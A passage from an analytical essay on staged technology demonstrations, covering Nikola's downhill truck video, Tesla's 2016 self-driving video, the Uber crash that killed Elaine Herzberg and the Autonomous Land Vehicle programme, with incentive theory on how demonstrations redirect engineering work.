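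People inside Nikola had known about the truck's condition for more than a year. The SEC's complaint cited an engineer who said in December 2016 that the truck had been "not even remotely ready to operate" when Nikola unveiled it. The indictment alleged that Milton then decided not to complete the prototype and that nobody did substantial further engineering on it. The SEC held both Milton and Nikola responsible, and the company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

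Park (2022), a law professor, notes in *Lying About Innovation* that founders accused of lying about a failed technology usually reply that they sincerely expected it to work eventually. That can be a good answer to a complaint about a missed launch date. It is a weak defense of Nikola's video of a truck rolling down a hill, because that truck already existed, and Milton's hopes for later trucks had no bearing on whether this one could drive.

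Someone watching the video on YouTube had no practical way to check it. A prospective partner could have asked to see the truck pull away on level ground, or to ride in it up a hill. Nate Anderson's firm, Hindenburg Research, exposed the trick in September 2020, more than two and a half years after the video appeared, and Nikola's shares dropped sharply, Fortune (2021) reported. Hindenburg is a short-seller, which profits when a share price falls, so its research calls for caution, but prosecutors later gave the same account of the hill.

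### Tesla

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every new car it built would have the hardware for full self-driving, with the software to follow. It released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, where the person at the wheel got out and the car parked itself. The video's opening text said, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons," then that he was not doing anything and "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, the chief executive, tweeted, "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)". *Top Tesla engineer confesses he staged an inaccurate self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Tesla had begun selling the self-driving option for as little as $3,000 a car.

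Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, had worked on the video as an engineer. In 2022 he described the filming under oath in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Elluswamy said that the car followed a predetermined route that Tesla had mapped in three dimensions, and that drivers had to take control during test runs. A test car also crashed into a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* reports that the team needed multiple takes to get a run without an intervention, and that Elluswamy sat in the back seat for some of the filming.

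Tesla's own figures suggest how selective its 2016 self-driving video was. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, when a driver takes over or the system gives up control. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles for 2016. *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* (Stumpf, 2023) reports that about 530 of those miles were driven in October, in the days before the video came out, with a disengagement roughly every 2.9 miles. According to Consumer Watchdog, nearly all the driving took place during three rainy days of testing, mainly to film advertising footage.

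If disengagements came at random, about 18% of runs on a five-mile route would have had none, and 530 miles is enough for more than a hundred such runs. On a ten-mile route only about 3% would have had none, but Tesla could still have expected one or two successful runs. So it could probably have got its film just by repeating the drive, without improving the software between takes. The real odds may have been better, since test drivers often take over out of caution.

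Mapping the route was not necessarily cheating, since Waymo relies every day on detailed maps that show its cars where the lanes and junctions are and leave them less to work out while driving. But Waymo maps the whole area where it carries passengers, so its cars get the same help in demonstrations and in regular service. Tesla's customers could not buy the technology that had guided the car in the video. When a lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the video showed how a production car performed at the time, he said it did not.

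He defended the video by saying that Tesla meant it "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016. Musk's emails from the time partly support him. According to Carscoops, Musk told the team, "Since this is a demo, it is fine to hardcode some of it", because Tesla would replace that code with production software later. Musk also wrote that he would tell the world what the car would be able to do, rather than what it could do on delivery.

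The opening text does not fit that defence, because it is in the present tense and mentions neither the map nor the future. Musk dictated the text, according to internal emails described in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023). InsideEVs reported that in another case over a fatal crash, a Florida trial judge wrote, "Absent from this video is any indication that the video is aspirational". An appeals court later reversed his ruling on punitive damages without discussing the video.

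Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* (2023) makes the best case for Tesla. It argues that the car did drive itself in the published take, that the need for many runs had been public since 2017, and that customers' cars could manage the same route by 2023. The first point makes two of the three sentences in the video's opening text defensible, since the man may well have done nothing during that take while the car drove itself. But he was not there only for legal reasons, as the other sentence claimed. Drivers were taking over about every three miles, so he was there mainly because the car might need him.

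The text was inaccurate in 2016 despite later improvements, and the public record came too late for the first buyers. Companies filed their disengagement reports the following January, about three months after the video. The journalist Harris then noticed, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, that all but a handful of Tesla's disengagements had happened in four cars over one long weekend, and suggested that the company might have been filming a promotional video. That was a good guess, but it required a reporter to read the filings closely.

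Tesla's filing with the state did not mention the crash into the fence. Tesla reported "no emergencies, accidents or collisions", according to BloombergNEF. This may have been correct, because the filing covered driving on public roads and the crash happened on Tesla's property.

Buyers could have asked for a ride on a route of their own choosing, or asked how many takes the video had needed. Tesla did give drivers accurate information elsewhere. Before first using its steering feature, they had to acknowledge that it did not make the car autonomous, according to the appeal judge Kuntz (2025) in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*. That warning covered the driver assistance already in the car, but it did not help a customer judge how close Tesla was to the self-driving system in the video.

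### How alike were they?

The three demonstrations differed in how much the technology had to work for them to succeed. With the demo app running, a failed Theranos machine could look the same as a working one, so guests learned almost nothing by watching it. Nikola's truck needed only wheels and brakes, because it was filmed rolling down a hill. Tesla's car needed some real ability to drive itself to complete its route, however many takes the team filmed. The hard-coding weakens this evidence a little, because Musk did not specify in his email which parts of the drive it covered. The video was still decent evidence for what Elluswamy said it was meant to show, but poor evidence that a customer's car would soon do the same.

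The concealments also had different consequences. Theranos hid the failures of a device it was offering to patients, who might make medical decisions based on wrong results, and it later voided every patient test it had reported from that device. Nikola hid the lack of a working drivetrain in a truck that nobody was driving, so it mostly put investors at risk. Tesla hid the conditions of a real drive, which could have led customers to pay for a feature they would not get for years, and perhaps to trust their cars too much in the meantime. However, the video's effect on drivers is hard to separate from that of Tesla's other claims and warnings.

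Comparisons to Theranos, common among critics who think an AI company is overselling its product, are usually overdrawn for a chatbot or coding agent that anyone can use. A customer who doubts the launch video can try their own task within minutes, repeat it and give it to a competitor's model. Researchers can do this on a much larger scale, as Li and colleagues did with their office tasks. The maker can still exaggerate, but it cannot choose their tasks or discard the answers it dislikes.

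Access alone is not enough for customers to tell whether a product works, though. Theranos's paying customers used its blood tests for about two years before the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2015 that the company was struggling with its technology. They gave blood in a shop and got back a number, and few could tell whether it was right. Someone who asks an AI model for medical advice may be in much the same position, while a programmer who asks it for code can at least run the code. Still, a doctor can test the same model on medical questions with known answers and publish the results, whereas Theranos's patients never got to operate the machine.

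The comparison is fairer for systems that outsiders cannot try, such as an unreleased model or a robot shown only in its maker's videos. Tesla's buyers in 2016 were in a similar position, because they could test-drive the car but not the self-driving software they were paying for.

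## Did preparing a ride for Uber's chief executive make its cars less safe?

Preparing a staged demonstration can do harm if engineers make the product worse to improve how it looks. The most serious accusation of this kind concerns Uber. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to take a demonstration ride about a month later, and some employees believed that preparations for it had weakened the car's ability to brake.

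Uber's engineers did limit the cars' braking, and this probably affected safety, but the evidence that they did so for a demonstration is much weaker.

### The plans for the ride

Most of that evidence comes from a Business Insider investigation of Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, published in November 2018. It drew on seven current and former employees, along with internal emails and meeting notes. The unit was spending at least $600 million a year and lagged behind its competitors. According to these sources, its head, Eric Meyhofer, and his senior colleagues feared that Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and end their well-paid jobs. Meyhofer liked to say that the unit needed to "sizzle". He and his colleagues planned to take Khosrowshahi for a ride around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

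By then, employees may no longer have had reason to fear that Khosrowshahi would close the programme. In *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* (2018), Matousek summarises a New York Times report that he had considered closing it but eventually decided it had long-term value. Employees were still anxious to show him progress.

In November 2017 Eric Hanson, a member of the product team, sent out a document that set goals for riders' comfort, including a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers wrote in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own in an emergency. They gave safety as their reason, saying that such manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if the safety driver did not take over in time and other motorists were not paying attention.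 A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

Hanson's limit was for the year-end demonstration, not for Khosrowshahi's ride, and the part of the engineers' email that Business Insider quotes mentions neither event. One employee made the connection to comfort, pointing out that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. The timing looks suspicious, but two days is not long to agree on a change like this, so the engineers may already have been discussing it.

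Uber was interested in comfort before Khosrowshahi arrived in the summer of 2017. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reported that the company was already counting the miles between "bad experiences", such as harsh braking. The leaked figures were from March 2017, when safety drivers in Arizona were taking over about once per mile, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Given that record, one bad experience per ride was an ambitious target.

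### How a smoother ride can be a more dangerous one

A car that recognises hazards early can be both safe and comfortable, because it has time to slow down gently. Comfort and safety conflict when the car's perception, the software that turns sensor readings into a list of objects, is immature. Several employees told Business Insider that Uber's cars sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles, though a spokesperson said the cars stopped only for actual branches.

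If a car brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there, it jolts its passengers and may get hit from behind. Engineers can slowly improve the car's perception, or they can much more quickly stop it from braking hard when it detects an obstacle. The quicker fix also suppresses braking for real obstacles, because the software can't yet tell them from false ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why a careful engineer might still switch off hard braking. Suppose the software raises 100 emergency alarms, of which 99 are false and one is a pedestrian. If the car brakes hard every time, and one false stop in 50 causes a rear-end collision, there will be about two such collisions. Switching off hard braking prevents them but leaves the safety driver to deal with the pedestrian. If the driver is always watching and reacts in time in 95% of cases, the engineer is accepting a 5% chance of hitting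 someone to avoid about two rear-end collisions, which is at least a debatable choice.

Now suppose the driver spends a third of the trip looking at a phone. The chance of failing to save the pedestrian rises from 5% to about 37%, but the ride is as smooth as before, so a chief executive in the back seat would feel no difference.

Engineers can also make the car wait before it brakes. Suppose 90 of the 99 false alarms disappear when the software takes another second to check. The car then avoids most unnecessary stops and still responds to the pedestrian, but at 43 mph it travels about 19 metres in that second.

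Better perception would solve both problems. If engineers cut the false alarms from 99 to four, the car could brake hard for every alarm and still give a far smoother ride. But the number of harsh stops would also fall if they merely disconnected the perception system from the brakes.

### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a lit road with a 45 mph limit.

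| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Her classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
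| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no time left to steer around her, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

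The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing that way.

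These faults used up more than four of the car's 5.6 seconds and were unrelated to comfort. The software did not predict a collision, so nothing triggered hard braking.

The limits on braking affected the car's response in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a very sudden increase in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert the driver to the delay. If it could still prevent a collision after that, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than using maximum braking to make the collision less severe.

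This design was less restrictive than the one in the early accounts. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, Uber said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The engineers' email of November 2017 therefore may not describe exactly what the car was running four months later. The NTSB does not say when Uber introduced the one-second pause.

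The recorded data show that the software kept tracking Herzberg but repeatedly mispredicted her path. The Information had earlier reported that the software dismissed her as a "false positive", something it could safely ignore, which would have fitted the suspicion that engineers had tuned the car to overlook things. As Brad Templeton pointed out in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* on his blog 4brad, that claim does not appear in the NTSB's report.

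### What could have saved her?

Herzberg's death had several causes, and any one of several changes might have prevented it. The second and third rows below are rough calculations from the NTSB's figures for speed, braking limits and road grip. The other rows come from the NTSB's report.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 39 mph |
| Uber's software brakes as soon as it recognises the emergency, within its own limits | Impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph |
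| The car brakes at that moment with all the force the road allows | A stop just short of her, or a much slower impact |
| Volvo's own emergency braking is on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| The safety driver is watching the road | The driver probably avoids the collision or makes it less severe |
| The car runs Uber's software of September 2018 | No collision, in Uber's simulation |

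Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and it had only 1.2 seconds.

Without those limits, the car would have had a good chance of at least making the collision survivable. Braking at full force, it needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so it might still have hit her, but at perhaps 15 mph. Slowing down would also have given her more time to get clear.

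Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the car avoided a collision by slowing enough for her to walk out of its way.

Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that its sensors would work perfectly. But Thatcham Research, in Britain, recreated the crash on a closed track with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

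Uber turned off the Volvo system because it conflicted with Uber's own, not to make the ride smoother. Both companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. These problems were real, but Uber and Volvo solved them within nine months of the crash.

Uber also removed the pause and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, but that result is less reassuring because by then it was testing the cars at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

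### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

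The NTSB listed three failures by Uber that contributed to the crash: poor assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of its safety drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* notes that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

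Visual Expert criticised the NTSB for naming the driver as the probable cause when its own evidence pointed strongly to the system around her. The criticism has some merit, because the NTSB itself wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so Uber should have expected some drivers to stop watching. But this driver's lapse went beyond ordinary inattention, since she was streaming a show even though Uber prohibited phone use.

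The NTSB's full report never mentions Khosrowshahi or the planned ride. That counts somewhat against the accusation, because investigators looked closely at Uber's safety culture and could explain the crash without it, but it doesn't rule the accusation out. The NTSB mainly examined whether the braking design was safe, and it relied on Uber's account of the motive. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the working group that examined the software, including the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit. The NTSB routinely works with the companies involved because they know their own systems best, but a company under investigation is unlikely to volunteer that it weakened the brakes to please its chief executive.

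### Why did Uber limit the braking?

The best evidence that the engineers were sincerely concerned about safety is their email. They gave colleagues this reason four months before the crash, when they had no death to justify. The danger they described was also plausible. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a sudden stop.

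But the engineers' reasoning depended on an attentive safety driver, and Uber had just made that less likely. In September and October 2017, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who had to watch the road and also record problems on a tablet. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its rules by using phones, though it seldom checked the camera footage. In the invented example, it is as if the engineers assumed a 5% chance of failure while their colleagues were raising it.

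Uber probably switched to one driver per car more to increase its test mileage than to prepare for Khosrowshahi's ride. The switch began before Hanson sent his document, and Uber told investigators that using one driver allowed it to run more test cars. Matousek reports that the fleet went from one million test miles in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash. Uber wanted to start a commercial service in Arizona by that December (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Uber said that the second person had been there to collect feedback rather than for safety, but the NTSB considered a second pair of eyes a safeguard regardless of the person's official job.

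Bonuses may have added to the hurry. A former engineer told Business Insider that "everything that drives bad behaviors was the bonus structure", which rewarded some staff for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had recently abolished them. It also admitted in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, Uber had a separate scheme for safety drivers, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the driver in the crash had earned an award for the last quarter of 2017.

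An engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer gave Business Insider a less sinister explanation: teams did not know what other teams had disabled. This fits the crash well. The software engineers relied on the safety driver, managers removed the second person, and the Volvo system was off because of its radar. Each decision was easier to defend if the other safeguards remained in place. Uber had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety manager and no formal safety plan that might have led someone to consider the decisions together. The head of operations handled safety as an extra duty.

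On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, sent a safety warning to Meyhofer, the software chief Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers, according to Packt Hub. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports his claim that one of Uber's cars was damaged roughly every other day in February, and quotes him as saying the company "shouldn’t be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He also complained that some drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained and were rarely fired for repeated infractions.

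Miller also described a near-crash in November 2017. When he urged colleagues to investigate it, they told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time". Smart Cities Dive reports that his email also said a car had driven onto the sidewalk and safety drivers had to take over every one to three miles.

His figures are hard to reconcile with the 37 incidents Uber recorded over 18 months, since damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone. He may have been counting minor damage, or cars under manual control. Even so, the email is strong evidence that executives had heard about careless drivers and unreliable software before Herzberg died. It is not evidence that preparing for the ride affected safety, because none of the complaints reported from it are about passenger comfort or Khosrowshahi.

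### How strong is the link?

Uber would probably have restricted hard braking even if nobody had planned a demonstration. Its cars raised false alarms, sudden stops were risky in traffic, and the company was already counting incidents of hard braking before Khosrowshahi arrived.

The demonstrations may have had more influence on how long the restriction lasted. Once the engineers had removed hard braking, every false stop they let back in would have counted against the target of one bad experience per ride. People tend to work on what their managers measure, which could help explain why the engineers restored some swerving but not hard braking. Uber also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, the month of Hanson's document, so the next important passenger they had to keep comfortable may well have been its chief executive. This evidence is circumstantial, and fear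 of rear-end collisions would also explain the engineers' choice.

Showing that the ride caused the change would require a message in which the engineers connected the two, or testimony from the people who made the decision. Business Insider published neither. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter, so their lawsuit never reached a trial that might have produced such evidence.

It is therefore reasonable to say that Uber's leaders wanted to impress Khosrowshahi and that the limits on braking made its tests more dangerous. The NTSB reached the latter conclusion without considering the leaders' motives. The claim that preparing for the ride caused Herzberg's death goes well beyond the evidence, since the car also failed to recognise her, its safety driver was not watching, and Volvo's system was off for unrelated reasons.

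Khosrowshahi never took the planned ride. Business Insider attributed this to the crash, but according to Morris, Uber said Khosrowshahi had cancelled his April trip to Phoenix for unrelated reasons. At a meeting six months after Herzberg's death, Meyhofer's senior team was told, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019."

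## How do demonstrations and launch dates redirect engineering and testing?

A coming demonstration gives engineers a reason to work on whatever the audience will see, which takes time from other work. Uber's planned ride for its chief executive may have affected its cars' braking in this way, though the evidence is circumstantial. The general mechanism, which economists explained in the 1980s and 1990s, is better understood. Detailed records from a military robot vehicle project in Colorado in the same period show how a schedule of public demonstrations can affect research.

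### Visible and hidden work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure and reward part of an employee's output. In their leading example, teachers paid according to pupils' scores on a test of basic skills may work harder, but may also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test leaves out.

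In the simplest version of the model, tiredness depends only on the total amount of work. Suppose an engineer can spend her time polishing a demonstration, which her boss will see, or making the product reliable in conditions that the demonstration avoids. She is happy to work 40 hours a week. Beyond that, each hour is more unpleasant than the last, and it would take about $5 to make up for the 45th and about $10 for the 50th. On a fixed salary she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she divides them as her boss wishes.

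Now the boss offers her $10 for each hour's worth of progress on the demonstration. She works 50 hours, all on the demonstration, because an hour of reliability work would tire her just as much and earn her nothing. Even at $1, she would work 41 hours, all on the demonstration. If the product is worthless without both kinds of work, the boss has paid extra and received nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such a case it is best not to reward the measurable task.

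They apply the same reasoning to deadlines. Contracts for remodelling a house rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable for the owner, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue this is because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner who pays for speed may get a hurried job with faults that are hard to see. By this logic, a launch date is safest when a company has good independent measures of the product.

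Few engineers would abandon all their hidden work for a dollar. Many take pride in it, and the two tasks are seldom perfect substitutes. The general version of the model allows for this. If the boss can measure the visible work exactly, the best reward for a little more of it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value of a little more visible work, B₂ is the value of a little more hidden work, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of hidden work that each extra unit of visible work displaces. Suppose both kinds are worth 1. If an hour on the demonstration displaces half an hour of hidden work, the right reward is 0.5. If it displaces an hour and a half, the reward is −0.5, which means the boss should discourage demonstrations. But if preparing the demonstration makes the hidden work easier, say because it forces the team to connect parts that it needed to connect anyway, the ratio is negative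 and the boss should reward the demonstration at more than its own value. Most disputes over whether demonstrations help or harm a project are about the sign and size of this ratio.

A boss may also reward showmanship without meaning to. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1988 that decision-makers have to rely on the people who know most about a project, who often have a personal stake in its survival and therefore every reason to be persuasive. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, calls these efforts to persuade "influence activities" and notes Milgrom and Roberts's conclusion that rigid rules can be a sensible response even when they look inefficient. For example, a company might promise a team two years of funding whatever happens at the quarterly reviews. It would be slow to cancel a bad project, but the team would have no reason to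 spend a month preparing for each review. A fixed schedule of public demonstrations is also a rigid rule, but it encourages teams to spend more time on showmanship.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a large computing programme. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that ambitious applications would "pull" basic research forward. One of these applications was the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), a driverless robot meant to scout battlefields. *Strategic Computing*, a history by Roland with Philip Shiman (2002), has a section called "The Tyranny of the Demonstration" about the ALV.

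DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, but computers in 1983 could execute only 30 to 40 million. Clint Kelly, who ran the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. He thought their answers were much too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". They objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers still considered too hard.

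Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract in August 1984. Late that year DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had originally planned, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The university groups that were supposed to supply the vehicle's new vision software were still waiting for their contracts. Two got them in January 1985 and others as late as that August, three months after the added demonstration.

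Martin therefore built the first version mostly from parts it could buy. In May the vehicle only had to follow about a kilometre of fairly straight paved road, and the rules allowed it to drive blind for up to a quarter of the way. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace, and used visual control for 870 of those metres. That November it had to take a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn round and come back. It was not allowed to drive blind this time, and it passed again.

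The successes concealed how erratic the vision system was. It could find the edge of the road in one test and lose it in the next, depending on the light. Glare from low autumn sun on pebbles in the tarmac caused errors, as did shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the road. The University of Maryland's first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. A third program handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly to use.

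With a demonstration always a few months away, Martin's engineers concentrated on what the next one required. After the first demonstration, they wrote that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept." An observer from a consulting firm worried that they were cutting corners by relying on the flat-ground program. A subcontractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot. Because the milestones rewarded speed, Martin also set aside research that was best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide an image into regions.

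The demonstrations also used up the vehicle itself. DARPA had intended it as a test bed where university researchers could try out experimental software. But in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole course, and had little time left for software that might contribute nothing on the day. The engine wore out before the end of the year. (Roland's figure of 100,000 miles by April 1986 must be too high, since the vehicle was then eighteen months old and would have had to average more than 7 mph day and night.)

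This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, and at least one person at DARPA did predict it. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the vision research, expected from the start that the contractor would be too busy meeting milestones to run experimental software, so he paid for a separate small vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. A prediction like this is better evidence than complaints from people who already know how a project turned out.

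Martin also saw the problem, and in July 1985 it proposed running two vehicles, one as a resource for the universities and one for demonstrations. The demonstration vehicle "would sacrifice generality in algorithms as necessary to meet demonstration objectives." Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the second worker has nothing to gain by neglecting work that is hard to measure. Leighty and Lane described a similar division between institutions, in which DARPA would develop the key technologies and an Army command would put on the demonstrations.

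Martin was too stretched to manage a second vehicle, so DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon to build one from a Chevrolet van. The university called it Navlab. It had room for computers and graduate students, and in early tests it moved at ten centimetres per second, which would have been embarrassingly slow at a press demonstration.

### Were the demonstrations to blame?

The ALV's last demonstration, in November 1987, was its best. It averaged 14 kilometres an hour, four more than required, and steered around plastic trash cans in the road. The next day a panel of officials and researchers met at the test site to decide what to do with it. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven", with engineers "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for a show. DARPA dropped the milestones, then cancelled the project the following April. The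 first phase had cost more than $13 million. Roland concludes that the ALV stifled the technology it was supposed to advance.

The critics had interests of their own, which may have biased them. Kanade's university was running the rival vehicle, and researchers who want freedom and funding will naturally think a contractor has too much of both. The demonstrations also weren't the only obstacle to using the ALV as a test bed. The vehicle was in Denver, far from most of the universities. Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system academics used, and had no connection to the ARPANET, the network over which they could have sent their programs.

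Roland's conclusion fits less well with what happened after the milestones ended. If demonstrations alone had kept researchers away from the vehicle, many should have come to use it in 1988. Few did, and those who came mostly wanted to collect images to take home. Carnegie Mellon had no demonstration schedule, yet it also gave up trying to combine other groups' software and wrote its own. The demonstrations may therefore have displaced a good deal of testing but not much integration, since the researchers showed little interest in integration anyway.

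Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws heavily on Roland's book, gives a more favourable account of the same history. It argues that DARPA's vision researchers had spent a decade on components with few clear uses, and that the vehicle was one of the first real tests of them. Annual spending on the field rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million once the programme began. Martin's staff kept their distance from the universities at first but became eager for help when they found out how hard the problem was. By 1987 the vehicle was running computers and software from the research programme. That summer it drove itself across open country around gullies and bushes, on a route it had chosen from a digital map. Lockheed Martin, which is the company's successor and so not a neutral source, credits the ALV with providing a platform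 for later military systems.

The most impressive later results came from Navlab. In 1995 one of its successors drove from Washington to San Diego with the computer steering 98% of the way, using methods developed by Dean Pomerleau, who had joined the project as a graduate student. His early work used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely discounted. Martin's engineers probably wouldn't have risked a public demonstration on them. But Navlab might never have been funded if the ALV had not been used to make the case for robot vehicles in Congress. Assigning research and demonstrations to separate teams seems to have worked better than assigning every team to research or every team to demonstrations would have.

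Another project in the same programme suggests that the kind of demonstration matters as much as the number. DARPA's battle-management system for the Navy was meant to help commanders at Pearl Harbor plan operations. Its developers put a test bed near the fleet's headquarters and fed it the same live data the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried each version and reported its faults. By 1987, some planning work that used to take fifteen hours took about ninety minutes. The developers still gave a formal demonstration to senior officials in August 1986, but officers had by then been testing the software for about two months on the data it would have to handle, so preparing for the demonstration was nearly the same work as preparing for real use.

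The comparison is imperfect because planning software was a much easier problem than computer vision in the 1980s, and the Navy wanted its system, while the Army had no requirement for a robot scout. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white. But the difference fits the model, because in Hawaii the visible work displaced very little of the hidden work.

Engineers often faced more complicated pressure than a choice between research and show. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project* (2008), Dan Shapiro recalls that a senior manager and a vice president came by while he was writing route-planning software for the ALV. One told him to "make it more AI-like" and the other wanted "a more engineering approach". DARPA was having the same argument and settled it in favour of engineering.

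Shapiro also describes learning something from his own demonstration. At a quarterly review, he clicked on a map to show how his program found the fastest route to a goal. As he chose goals closer to the vehicle, the detours became stranger. Eventually the program directed the vehicle away from a goal right beside it and around a long ridge, because driving on a road was so much faster. He told the sponsor they had just spent $200,000 "to learn that roads are a good idea." A presenter who kept to a rehearsed path would have stopped after the first click and missed this behavior.

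### Bill Gates's biology exam

An influential visitor can redirect research by saying what would impress him. In 2022 Bill Gates told OpenAI's leaders over dinner that he doubted large language models could work and would stay sceptical until one could do something that required critical thinking, such as passing an Advanced Placement biology exam. His opinion mattered because he had co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. According to a New York Times article quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Ego, Fear and Money*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned five months later and gave GPT-4 the exam.

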